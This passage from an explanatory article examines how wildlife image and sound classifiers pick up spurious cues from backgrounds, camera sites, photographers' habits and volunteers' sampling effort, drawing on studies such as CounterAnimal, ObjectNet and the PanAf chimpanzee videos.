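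The study shows that accuracy falls at new sites, but it doesn't show which cues the network used. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that a model learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations "rather than with the animals themselves". That probably explains much of the drop, but the 2018 study had no test in which only the background changed. One of its example failures suggests another cause, because the network misclassified a bobcat as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, when the bobcat was in an unfamiliar pose.

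### What remains after cropping

Cropping cut the error at the training sites by more than half, which suggests that the background was not the only problem. If it had been, cropping should have helped mainly at the new sites and raised the error at the training sites, where it removes scenery that helps to predict the species.

The most likely reason is that cropping also enlarges the animal. The network shrinks every picture to 299 pixels square, so an animal that spans a tenth of the frame is about 30 pixels across. In a crop, the animal fills nearly the whole picture, which makes it easier to recognize at any site. Because cropping removes scenery and adds detail at the same time, this comparison can't show how much of the new-site error came from the background.

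Whether cropping narrowed the gap depends on the measure, and no single measure is the right one. The difference in error rates fell from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but their ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.40. The odds ratio fell slightly, from 2.96 to 2.74. A substantial site effect remained on all three measures.

Some of it may still come from the background, since a rectangular crop includes the ground around the animal's legs. In *Copy-paste augmentation improves automatic species identification in camera trap images*, Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues changed the background more directly by cutting animals out of their pictures, pasting them onto empty scenes, and adding the results to the training set. Detection scores at new sites rose by about 8% relative to their earlier values. However, the empty scenes came from the test sites, so the network had already been trained on images of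 those places. The gain is also modest for a method that directly breaks the link between animals and backgrounds.

The camera's angle, distance and flash also affect how the animal looks, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. A network that has seen bobcats only from the side and under infrared light may fail on one photographed head-on with a white flash, even if it has ignored the scenery. Beery's team found that detectors, which only had to locate animals, lost much less performance at new sites than classifiers did. The detectors' score fell from about 77% to 71% on single frames, and hardly at all on whole bursts. A detector doesn't need to name the species, so a site's species mix gives it little help. The detectors differed from the classifiers in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the link between site and species caused the classifiers' larger loss.

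In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) used only images cropped to the animals, from three regions of rural Japan. In one region, they repeatedly trained a classifier on all but one camera placement and tested it on the one left out. Among the five largest placements, accuracy ranged from 66% in the upper part of a broadleaf wood to 47% in a field. Accuracy differed even among three positions within the same wood (66%, 63% and 61%).

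The field was also the placement where two human experts agreed least on the labels. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.396. The low accuracy there may therefore be partly due to pictures that are hard for anyone to identify.

The high confidence of some mistakes suggests a proxy more strongly. When Inoshita and colleagues left the whole region out of training, the classifier labelled some of its hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer, the most common species in the dataset, with 97–99% confidence. If the pictures had merely been unclear, the classifier's confidence should have been lower.

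### Whether automatic capture removes human bias

Biologists choose where to put camera traps, but not when each photo is taken. Beery's team wrote that because the cameras fire automatically, "there is no human bias", though they also wrote that biologists put the traps in "locations of interest".

*The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) uses chimpanzee videos from a programme that divided each study area into a grid of one-kilometre squares and put one camera in each. The grid spread the cameras evenly, but the programme designed its collection method to maximise the chance of filming apes on the ground, so the backgrounds are a sample of places where people expected chimpanzees.

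Placing the cameras at random would remove this preference but not the cue, because the habitat would still determine both which animals appear and what the background looks like.

The trigger also affects which animals a camera records. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies, notes that the trigger can miss cold-blooded animals because it usually needs a temperature difference. One team in the review instead ran video cameras continuously at 27 sites. Frogs made up 28.7% of the resulting dataset, which also had many spiders, lizards and scorpions.

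### Predicting chimpanzee behaviour from empty videos

Brookes and colleagues tested how much the scenery reveals when the task is to recognise what a chimpanzee is doing rather than identify species. They paired each of 5,070 fifteen-second chimpanzee videos with a chimpanzee-free video from the same camera, usually recorded within an hour. The footage came from 389 camera locations in 14 national parks across six African countries. Volunteers labelled the behaviours, and experts grouped them into 14 classes.

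The researchers trained some models on the chimpanzee videos and others on the empty ones, giving each empty video the labels of the chimpanzee video it was paired with. They then tested every model on chimpanzee videos. In one version of the test, the training and test videos shared camera locations. In the other, all the test locations were new, as in the WILDS benchmark for species recognition.

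The three models were a 2D network, which processes each frame separately, a 3D network, which also compares frames over time, and MViT-V2, a transformer for video. The score in the table is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks videos that show a behaviour above those that don't, averaged over the behaviours.

| Training videos | Model | Shared locations | New locations |
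|---|---|---|---|
| With chimpanzees | 2D network | 41.3 | 18.1 |
| With chimpanzees | 3D network | 49.3 | 30.9 |
| With chimpanzees | MViT-V2 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Empty | 2D network | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| Empty | 3D network | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Empty | MViT-V2 | 32.7 | 24.0 |
| None (behaviour frequencies only) | Baseline | 14.7 | 14.9 |

According to the paper, background-only models reached at least 65% of normal performance. For the two stronger models at shared locations, the 65% figure comes from chimpanzee videos with the animal masked out, and empty videos give about 64%. Both figures make the background look more informative than it is, because a predictor that sees no video scores 14.7. Measured from that baseline, the background-only versions of the 3D network and MViT-V2 achieved about half of the normal gain at shared locations and 41–45% at new ones.

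Much of the predictive information in the empty videos was specific to particular cameras. MViT-V2 scored 18.0 points above the baseline at familiar locations but 9.1 points above it at new ones. The 3D network's advantage fell from 17.0 points to 6.5. The advantage that remains at new locations must come from features that recur across sites, such as paths that chimpanzees travel along and trees they climb.

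These results show that the background is a cue for behaviour, but not how much a model relies on it when a chimpanzee is also visible. The normal models lost between 16 and 23 points at new locations. Heavy reliance on the background could explain that drop, but so could the changes in camera angle and lighting.

In another experiment on how background affects training, the researchers added empty frames to the end of the chimpanzee videos, kept the original labels, and trained on random stretches of the result. This imitates a common fault in camera-trap video, where the camera keeps recording after the animal leaves. When they added as many empty frames as original ones, MViT-V2's score, in a version that gives common behaviours more weight, fell by 0.4 points at locations shared with the training set and 6.4 at new ones, so testing only at the shared locations would have missed nearly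 all of the drop.

### Adding and subtracting the background

Brookes and colleagues also tried giving a model the background separately. They took one network trained on chimpanzee videos and one trained on empty videos, froze both, joined their features and trained a small classifier on top. With the 3D network, this raised the score by 4.3 points at shared locations and 8.3 at new ones. With MViT-V2, the gains were 2.0 and 2.8 points, but the score that gives more weight to common behaviours fell.

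Their other method subtracts the background. During training, a single network processes the chimpanzee video and its empty partner, and the researchers combine the two sets of features as

$$z = z_F - (1-\alpha)\,z_B$$

where $z_F$ comes from the chimpanzee video, $z_B$ comes from the empty one, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 over the course of training. At first the model therefore works with what is left after removing the background's features in full. By the end nothing is subtracted, so the finished model doesn't need an empty video.

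Steadily increasing $\alpha$ raised the 3D network's score at new locations from 30.9 to 36.3 and MViT-V2's from 35.3 to 39.0. The gains at shared locations were smaller, at 3.5 and 2.3 points. The 2D network did not improve with this method, but subtracting the empty video's pixels from the chimpanzee video's raised its score at new locations from 18.1 to 25.8. Pixel subtraction lowered the other two models' scores at new locations.

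Adding and subtracting the background can both help, possibly because both methods distinguish the scenery from the rest of the model's input. A classifier that receives the background separately can learn to discount it as well as to use it, so the gain from adding a background stream does not prove that the scenery is good evidence of behaviour. The combined model also had more features, which could account for some of its advantage.

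### Whether a termite mound is a proxy or evidence

Brookes and colleagues mention termite mounds, where chimpanzees feed, among the features that predict behaviour. Unlike a boulder that happens to stand in front of one camera, a mound gives chimpanzees something to eat, so its link with feeding should hold in forests outside the training data. A person watching a blurred video would be right to take the mound into account.

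A model that uses mounds to predict feeding cannot detect changes in how often chimpanzees feed there. Suppose that 60% of the videos from cameras at mounds show feeding, and that a model predicts feeding whenever a mound is visible. It will be right for most of these videos. If the termites then decline and the true share falls to 20%, the model will still predict feeding in every video. Brookes and colleagues value behaviour data because changes in behaviour can be an early sign of changes in a population's health, and this model would miss such a change. It would also be useless for testing whether chimpanzees feed more at mounds than elsewhere, because it predicts feeding wherever there is a mound.

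Whether the mound is a problem therefore depends on what the model is used for and how much weight it gives the mound. The mound is helpful evidence for sorting an archive so that people can find feeding videos quickly. But it is a proxy feature if the goal is to measure how often chimpanzees feed, because its link with feeding can change while the mound stays the same. A model can reasonably rely on the mound to classify an unclear video, as long as a clear view of a resting chimpanzee outweighs it.

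### New cameras and new habitats within one survey

A new location usually means both a new camera position and a somewhat different habitat. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (Norman, Bischoff and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of these two changes using pictures from a survey in Malaysian Borneo. Every camera was the same model, so differences in hardware can't explain the results. Ecologists had graded the forest at each camera on a five-step scale, from undisturbed forest to open ground.

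In one experiment, the researchers split the pictures by capture event, so the same cameras supplied both training and test pictures. In another, they kept 10% of the cameras at each disturbance level out of training. They scored the network by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of each species' pictures that it finds.

| Test pictures, for a network trained on one disturbance level | Mean F1 |
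|---|---|
| Familiar cameras, same disturbance level | 0.76 |
| New cameras, same disturbance level | 0.32 |
| New cameras, different disturbance level | 0.27 |

Performance fell by 0.44 when the network was tested on a new camera in the same type of forest, and by only another 0.05 when the type of forest changed as well. The two experiments didn't use identical data, so the first figure is approximate. Even so, the network seems to have learned individual places, because the change of habitat should have mattered much more if it had mainly learned which animals live in scrub and which in dense forest.

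Training on four disturbance levels instead of one, with the same total number of pictures, raised F1 at new cameras from 0.32 to 0.44 in levels included in training and from 0.27 to 0.41 in other levels. At cameras used in training, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.74. A mixed training set of fixed size has fewer pictures from each camera, which makes any one site harder to learn, so the benefit may come from the number of cameras as much as from the range of habitats.

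Cropping had a much larger effect than variety. With training pictures from all five disturbance levels, it raised F1 at new cameras from 0.47 to 0.77. As in the 2018 study, it did not fully close the gap between new and familiar cameras. F1 fell short of a perfect score by 0.23 at new cameras and by 0.13 at familiar ones. Variety still helped when the pictures were cropped. F1 at unseen disturbance levels rose from 0.62 to 0.73 as the number of training levels increased from one to four.

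### Models trained on many sites

Not every model drops this much. In the studies that Alsini reviewed, the loss outside the training data ranged from about six points to nearly seventy, though the studies used different measures. Most of the models that avoided steep losses were trained on pictures from many places. The review also found that only 62% of the studies tested beyond their training data, a share that has shown no upward trend since 2020. Such tests can greatly change a model's score. One detector scored 96% when its training and test pictures overlapped, but 26% in the field.

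*Democratising Camera Trap AI* describes a study in Gabon in which Whytock and colleagues got much better results. Their model was 90% accurate on 23,868 images from 227 stations that were not in its training data. An average over 227 stations is also more reliable than an average over nine.

Fergus found something similar in Britain in 2026. His classifiers had an average F1 score of about 0.99 on held-back pictures from his own archive and were 89–91% accurate on pictures from a separate citizen-science project. Because the two measures differ and the second test included empty frames, the gap between the results isn't a clean estimate of how much worse the classifiers perform at a new site.

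Some pictures in the separate project were also in his training archive. Fergus removed them, but other pictures from the same contributors could still have come from cameras that had supplied training images. So he also tested 1,850 images from 26 contributors whose pictures didn't overlap with the archive. His two classifiers scored 90.5% and 90.6% on these, no worse than on the full set. There was no sign that familiar sites had inflated the results, although the smaller test couldn't detect a difference of one or two percentage points.

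The two classifiers learned from the same British pictures but started from different pretrained networks. The older one mislabeled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, which didn't occur in the test set, and the newer one made this mistake 126 times. The training pictures alone therefore don't determine how a classifier fails at new sites.

A classifier with high average accuracy can still do much worse at some types of site. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) tests a classifier for African tropical forests in three settings. The classifier was 89% accurate in the forest interior and 86% at the edge of a park, but only 72% on riverbanks. The previous version was equally accurate in the interior but only 62% accurate at the park edge. The new version has 64 animal classes, up from 35, so some of the earlier errors at the edge may have come from missing classes rather than from the scenery.

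## Photographers' choices as cues

Unlike a biologist setting up a camera trap, a person holding a camera chooses for every picture which animal to photograph, from what distance and side, against what background, and whether to share the result. Photographers' habits in making these choices become cues when they differ between species. If photographers hold up fish but not birds, for example, a hand in the picture helps predict the label. When photographers center every animal in the frame, its position can't help a model tell species apart, although the model may do badly on an animal at the edge.

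### From choosing an animal to uploading a picture

Much of the evidence on these habits comes from ImageNet, whose makers found its pictures through web searches. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check the 13,450 wild-animal pictures in ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 269 classes.

The choice of animal matters even within a class. Blue jays, which live in North America, make up 62% of the "jay" pictures, although the world has 49 species of jay. Blue plumage is therefore a good cue for "jay" in this collection and a bad one for a green jay. The black-footed ferret is rare and nocturnal, so few people ever photograph one. Only 2 of its 50 pictures show the right species, and nearly all the others show pet ferrets inside houses. If the training pictures are similar, a model could learn that a living room indicates an endangered wild animal. (Where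 and when volunteers go out also affects which animals they photograph.)

How close a photographer gets depends partly on the animal. An insect may let a photographer come within a few centimetres, which a deer seldom does, so the animal's size in the frame can help to predict its species. Photographers also tend to fill the frame with their subject. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes a test in which an operator moved objects towards and away from a robot's camera. A network trained on ImageNet failed mainly when the object was far away and looked small, which fits earlier findings that networks trained on close-up pictures handle changes of scale poorly. However, objects that look small also take up fewer pixels, so they would be harder to recognise after any training.

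People also tend to photograph a given kind of object from the same side. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would photograph a television from behind. It rendered each of its test objects in 3D from 12 random orientations, and image models scored far lower on one random view than when a correct answer on any of the 12 was enough. Part of that gap arises because 12 attempts give a model more chances to be right. With animals, the usual viewpoint can vary by species. If people photograph butterflies from above and herons from the side, a model can use the viewpoint as a cue to the species.

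The background of an animal photo depends on where people can get near the animal, as well as on where it lives. Many of ImageNet's jellyfish seem to be in aquariums, and some of its hartebeest are dead, with the hunter beside them. Photographers may also use different equipment for different species, such as a long lens for birds and a phone for beetles. Stojnić's team found that camera settings leave traces in the pixels.

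Finally, the photographer decides which frames to upload. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) note in *ObjectNet* that collections drawn from photo-sharing sites contain only pictures that people wanted to share, which leaves out many backgrounds, angles and lighting conditions. Photographers may accept worse pictures of rare subjects. If birdwatchers upload even the blurred frames of a rare duck but mostly sharp ones of a common duck, blur becomes a cue for the rare duck, as reeds did for grebes in the earlier example.

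### The tench in the angler's hands

The tench, a freshwater fish, is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that their network often identified it by fingers in front of a greenish background. Photographs of tench typically show someone holding up the fish, so fingers are highly predictive of the class.

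The design of the network, called BagNet, makes this easy to see. It scores each small patch of a picture separately for every class, then averages the scores:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_c(\text{patch}_i)$$

Here $c$ is the class and $N$ is the number of patches. A patch's score doesn't depend on the rest of the picture, so a patch of fingers adds the same amount to the "tench" score whether or not there is a fish above it. Even with 33 × 33 pixel patches from 224 × 224 pixel pictures, BagNet put the correct class among its top five 87.6% of the time.

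Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found people in 61.6% of the pictures of tench and four other fish (barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), compared with 6.7% of all the wildlife pictures. These five classes make up less than 2% of the wildlife pictures but about 17% of those that include people. If anglers hold up both tench and salmon, a model can't tell the two apart by fingers alone, so it may rely partly on the greenish background.

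BagNet can't use the shape of a whole fish, which may make it depend on fingers more than an ordinary network would. Brendel and Bethge tested four ordinary networks by covering the patches that mattered most to BagNet. This lowered the networks' confidence more than covering random patches did, although the deeper networks were less affected. The result suggests that ordinary networks use many of the same patches, but the test covered ImageNet as a whole, not just the tench. BagNet also made little use of the forest behind a deer, so a background that looks like an obvious cue to a person may contribute little.

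An app for anglers could rely on fingers to recognize tench for years without anyone noticing, because its users would send in the same kind of picture as the training data, with the fish held in someone's hands. It would be more likely to fail on a tench photographed underwater, or on another species in an angler's hands.

### ObjectNet's attempt to control the photographer

Barbu and colleagues tried to break these links by telling photographers where and how to photograph each object. They paid people to photograph household objects at home. For each picture, their software randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An animated box on the phone's screen showed how to turn the object and where to stand. The instructions almost never included an example picture, because seeing one might have led people to choose similar-looking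 objects.

The ObjectNet project collected 95,824 pictures from 5,982 people and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by people who didn't have the object. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40–45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. One of them, ResNet-152, was right 29% of the time, while people scored about 95% in a preliminary test.

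To explain the drop, Barbu's team ranked the rooms, rotations and viewpoints for each class from best to worst and averaged the results. The best and worst differed by 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. This method exaggerates the gaps, because even a factor that made no difference would have a best and a worst setting by chance. With about 40 pictures per class in each room, chance alone could produce a gap of around ten points. The total drop is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much each factor contributed. Other things in the room also contributed, since networks do considerably better on the same pictures when given only the object.

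A second test gives better evidence that ObjectNet has fewer easy cues than other collections. On 11 other datasets, retraining with eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. On ObjectNet, the same retraining raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 pictures per class raised it only to 50%. If pictures of a class share a usual background or angle, a model can learn it from a few examples. Random instructions remove much of that advantage, but not all of it. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that people held some kinds of object more often than others, so a hand in the picture could still help a model predict the label.

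Scores on ObjectNet have risen sharply since 2019. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025) reached 88.2% on the 113 shared classes without training on ObjectNet, slightly above its 85.4% on ImageNet's validation pictures. It learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. The comparison with 2019 is loose, because the newer model matches pictures to written class names, while the older networks had fixed ImageNet outputs. Using only the 113 classes also gives an advantage to models that do well on ImageNet. On all 313 classes, the same model scored 79.0%, and an older model, InternVL-C, scored 67.2%, down from 80.6% on the 113. Even so, unusual angles and rooms reduce the best models' accuracy much less than they did in 2019.

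Researchers can't use ObjectNet to test whether models rely on photographers' choices to recognize wildlife, because the dataset excludes living things. They also can't place wild animals in randomly chosen locations, so they have to sort existing photographs instead.

### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used pictures from iNaturalist to test CLIP, a type of model that learns by matching web images with their captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a vulture", and picks the closest match.

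The researchers searched iNaturalist for animals that are also ImageNet classes and took the latest 300–800 photographs of each. They removed pictures that had wrong labels or damaged pixels, showed more than one kind of animal, or showed the animal largely hidden or too small. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand, using 14 categories such as snow, grass, sky and "human".

Wang and colleagues next ran one CLIP model on the pictures and kept the classes in which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each class, pictures with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy pictures and 5,926 hard ones. Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as having common and less common backgrounds, but they assigned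 the groups by the model's accuracy and did not count how often each background appears in CLIP's training data.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.63% | Earth | 68.87% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

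These results overstate the effect because the researchers used the same model to choose the groups, which picked out chance differences along with real ones. Other models provide a fairer test, and all of them also did worse on the hard pictures. In the table below, LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned web images whose names include their approximate sizes. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are increasingly large networks. The last column is the error rate on hard pictures divided by the error rate on easy ones.

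| Model | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 | 1.92 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 1.75 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90 | 63.31 | 17.59 | 1.92 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 1.90 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 1.85 |
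| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 | 1.83 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 | 1.70 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP networks have smaller drops and that more training data hardly helps by itself. Going from 400 million pictures to 2 billion reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 by only 1.6 points. They also conclude that carefully filtered data helps more, as the DataComp result shows.

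However, filtered data cut ViT-L/14's errors by about 40% on both easy and hard pictures, so the drop in accuracy shrank but the ratio of hard-picture errors to easy-picture errors stayed almost the same. The larger networks show no clear fall in this ratio either. Both improvements could therefore come from better recognition in general, not from less reliance on the background. Wang's team reached the same conclusions after allowing for the models' accuracy on easy pictures, so the answer depends on how one measures the gap.

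They also found that models trained on ImageNet were more robust on this test than CLIP models. This was surprising because CLIP had done better on earlier tests, but researchers had built most of those around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. CounterAnimal is biased in the other direction, since a CLIP model's failures determined its groups. The ImageNet models' advantage is also modest between models with similar accuracy on the easy pictures. ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B are almost level on the hard ones, and ConvNeXt-L beats the DataComp model by 1.6 points. In the comparison least favourable to CLIP, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 trails an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 by 4.7 points.

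CLIP's training method, which matches images to captions, doesn't seem to offer any special protection against relying on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues proved that a simplified linear model trained this way, with one reliable feature and one background feature, uses the background when it is a strong enough cue. They also trained CLIP models further on artificial pictures in which each of nine objects usually had its own background colour. When the colours changed, caption matching was no more robust than ordinary supervised training, even with captions that named the colour.

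### How much of the drop comes from the background

In CounterAnimal, a different background often comes with a different view of the animal. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched. Flamingos also appear in different poses in the air and in water. The hard pictures may therefore be hard mostly because of how the animal appears, rather than because of the background.

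Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the background. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each picture, replaced everything except the animal with grey, then cropped and enlarged the result. For a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, the gap between easy and hard pictures fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They conclude that the hard pictures are harder by about 8–10 points for reasons other than the background.

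As with the cropped camera-trap pictures, some of the improvement may come from enlarging the animal. The researchers also used the correct label to pick out the animal, though the gap was nearly the same (8.8 points) when they did so without the label. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as an extra channel alongside the whole picture, the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. Because the background could still affect AlphaCLIP's predictions, this small drop is weaker evidence that the background doesn't matter than it would be if the background had been removed.

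*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines individual mistakes. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks the model from using each group in turn, and measures how much the picture's match with the caption weakens. If the groups that matter most lie mainly outside the animal, the method attributes the mistake to the background.

The tested CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The share of these mistakes caused by the background was almost the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Background-driven mistakes therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones, explaining only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most mistakes (60.4%), the model confused animals that look alike, such as when it called a jaguar a cheetah while focusing on the animal itself.

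These figures probably understate the role of the background. Suppose a spotted coat adds ten units of evidence to both "jaguar" and "cheetah", and open grassland adds one unit to "cheetah". A map of the evidence would show that the model relied almost entirely on the animal, even though the grassland decided the answer. A mistake between look-alikes can therefore also be caused by the background, just as the camera site decided the blurred cases in the earlier example with coyotes and bobcats.

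In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to put every object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Their method attributed only 15.6% of the mistakes on the edited pictures to the background, or about 7.5% of all the pictures. The editing may have damaged some objects, and a few of the settings must have looked very odd, but the mismatch also suggests that a background can change an answer without dominating the map.

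They also varied the view. Making the object smaller reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share of the mistakes from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy nearly as much, to 26.1%, but barely changed the background-driven share (16.8%). The photographer's distance from the animal therefore affects how much a model relies on the background. Even with ViT-bigG, a large network, the background-driven share for small objects was 32.7%, about the same as with much smaller models.

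CounterAnimal still shows a consistent loss of accuracy on certain groups of real photographs, but the loss doesn't measure reliance on the background. In the two critical studies, estimates of the background's share of the loss range from about a tenth to two fifths. The lower estimate is probably too low, and the higher one includes some effect of size.

The criticism does less to rule out an effect of photographers' choices, because photographers also choose the viewpoint and the distance. A model that recognises vultures only from below, with their wings spread, may still have learned a habit of the photographers. If the training data contain too few perched vultures, the model will miss perched vultures. If the model uses the spread-wing outline as a shortcut to the label, the outline is a proxy feature, and the model should also mistake other birds in the same pose for vultures. CounterAnimal's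 accuracy scores measure only how often a model misses the right animal. Testing for the second kind of mistake would require pictures of other species in the vulture's usual pose and setting.

### Aimed and always-on sound recordings

Sound collections have a similar divide. A birdwatcher who records a song usually gets close to one bird, points a microphone at it and trims the recording before uploading it. An always-on microphone, like a camera trap, stays in one place and records whatever is within range, including faint calls, several birds at once and long stretches with no birds.

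A recordist's choices can predict the bird species just as a photographer's can. Dippers live along fast streams, so most recordings of them are likely to contain running water. If a model learns to associate the water with the bird, it may keep detecting dippers from a microphone beside a stream even when none are calling. Other birds singing in the background can also become cues, particularly when the label names only the bird the recordist meant to record.

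Kahl, Wood and colleagues (2021) tested BirdNET, a widely used network that identified 984 bird species at the time, on two kinds of recordings. On 22,960 recordings of single species, its mean average precision was 0.791. On 286 hours of fully annotated recordings from microphones left in the field, its F0.5 score was 0.414. F0.5 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false detections than to finding every call. Because the measures differ, subtracting one score from the other would be misleading. Overlapping and distant calls would also be difficult for a model that had learned no proxies, so the field score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from recordists' habits.

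## Sampling effort as a cue

Photographers and sound recordists decide where and when to look, as well as what each example contains. Sampling effort is the amount of looking done at a place and time, whether or not anyone recorded anything. It is seldom visible in a single photograph, but it affects how many examples of each species a model learns from.

### How effort enters a model

One route is through the label frequencies. These tip the balance in unclear pictures, as the camera site did in the example with coyotes and bobcats. For species A and B, the best predictor's odds are

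$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{picture})}{P(B \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture} \mid A)}{P(\text{picture} \mid B)} \times \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of training pictures. Suppose A and B are equally numerous, but A lives near towns and B lives in the hills, so volunteers have uploaded ten pictures of A for every one of B. A blurred picture whose features favour B by four to one then gets the label A, with odds of 2.5 to one.

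Guessing A for the blurred animal is reasonable if the picture comes from the same volunteers, but not if it comes from a survey that spends equal time in towns and hills. The factor of ten reflects where the volunteers went, not how many animals live in each place.

Sampling effort can also enter a model through inputs that describe the place or date. Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where a species lives from factors such as climate, elevation and land cover. An identification app can use similar predictions to favour species that occur nearby. *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models* (Phillips, Dudík and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a widespread species recorded only near roads and towns. If the roads follow ridges and the towns stand on fertile soil, the model will associate the species with ridges and fertile soil, although these only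 predict where people looked.

Differences in sampling effort sometimes cancel out. If visitors to a valley record both species A and species B whenever they meet them, ten times as many visits produce ten times as many records of each, and the ratio between the two stays the same. An app that compares the species within that valley is then unaffected by how often people visit, but its comparison is still biased if visitors record one species more readily than the other. For example, if visitors photograph every orchid but walk past most of the sedges, the records overstate the ratio of orchids to sedges however many people come.

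### Two regions with the same encounter rate

Suppose birdwatchers make 1,000 visits to one region and 100 to another, and find a certain species on 20% of their visits to each. They would record it 200 times in the first region and 20 times in the second. A model that uses only these records would estimate that the species is ten times as common in the first region. Dividing the records by the number of visits gives 0.2 in both regions. Collecting more records in the same way would not correct the model's estimate, because doubling the number of visits to each region would give 400 and 40 records, which is the same ratio.

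Even after dividing by effort, the estimate based on fewer visits is less reliable. Finding the species on 20 of 100 visits is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 28%, while finding it on 200 of 1,000 visits narrows the range to about 17.5% to 22.5%.

The rate is also a product of two quantities:

$$\text{encounter rate} = \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

Occurrence is the chance that the species is present during a visit, and detection is the chance that the visitor notices and identifies it when it is present. Suppose the species is present on 25% of visits to the first region, where experienced observers find it 80% of the time, and on 40% of visits to the second, where beginners find it 50% of the time. The encounter rate is 20% in both regions, although the species is more common in the second. An analyst would need to know how people searched, as well as how many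 visits they made, to see this difference.

### Where and when volunteers look

Di Cecco, Barve and colleagues (2021), in *Observing the Observers*, analysed about 31 million iNaturalist observations from 2008 to 2019. Users uploaded 37% more observations per day on weekends than on weekdays. Only 22% more people were active per day, so the average active user recorded more on weekends.

Recording mostly on weekends can create a false biological trend. The first Saturday in June falls one day earlier each year, or two days earlier in a leap year, until the calendar resets after roughly seven years. If people record a flower mainly on Saturdays, a series of five to ten years may suggest that it is blooming earlier when its bloom time hasn't changed. Di Cecco and colleagues point out that grouping the records by week removes this error but makes the dates less precise. Growth in the number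 of people using the site creates a similar problem, because with more people looking, someone is likely to spot the first flower of the year sooner.

Volunteers' choice of place is more uneven than their choice of day. Developed land covers 5% of the contiguous United States but accounted for 38% of its iNaturalist observations. Among people with fewer than five observations in total, the share was 58%. eBird collects bird lists from volunteers, and its guide for analysts describes a similar preference for places near home, roadsides and sites known to have many species.

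The most active 1% of iNaturalist users contributed about 62% of the observations identified to species, and the top 10% contributed about 87%. The median user had made six such observations, of six different species. The most active users' interests therefore affect the whole collection. Among users with at least 50 identified observations, about 30% recorded almost nothing but plants and another 15% concentrated on birds.

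Trails and roads also make unrelated species appear together in the data. In *Finding Inter-species Associations on Large Citizen Science Datasets*, Deutsch (2025) gives the example of a wetland path from which people upload observations of both distant herons and nearby beetles. Most people don't correct the herons' coordinates, so the records put both animals in the same spot. A model that used the coordinates could then learn to predict marsh beetles from herons at a finer scale than their shared habitat justifies.

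### Other species' records as a measure of effort

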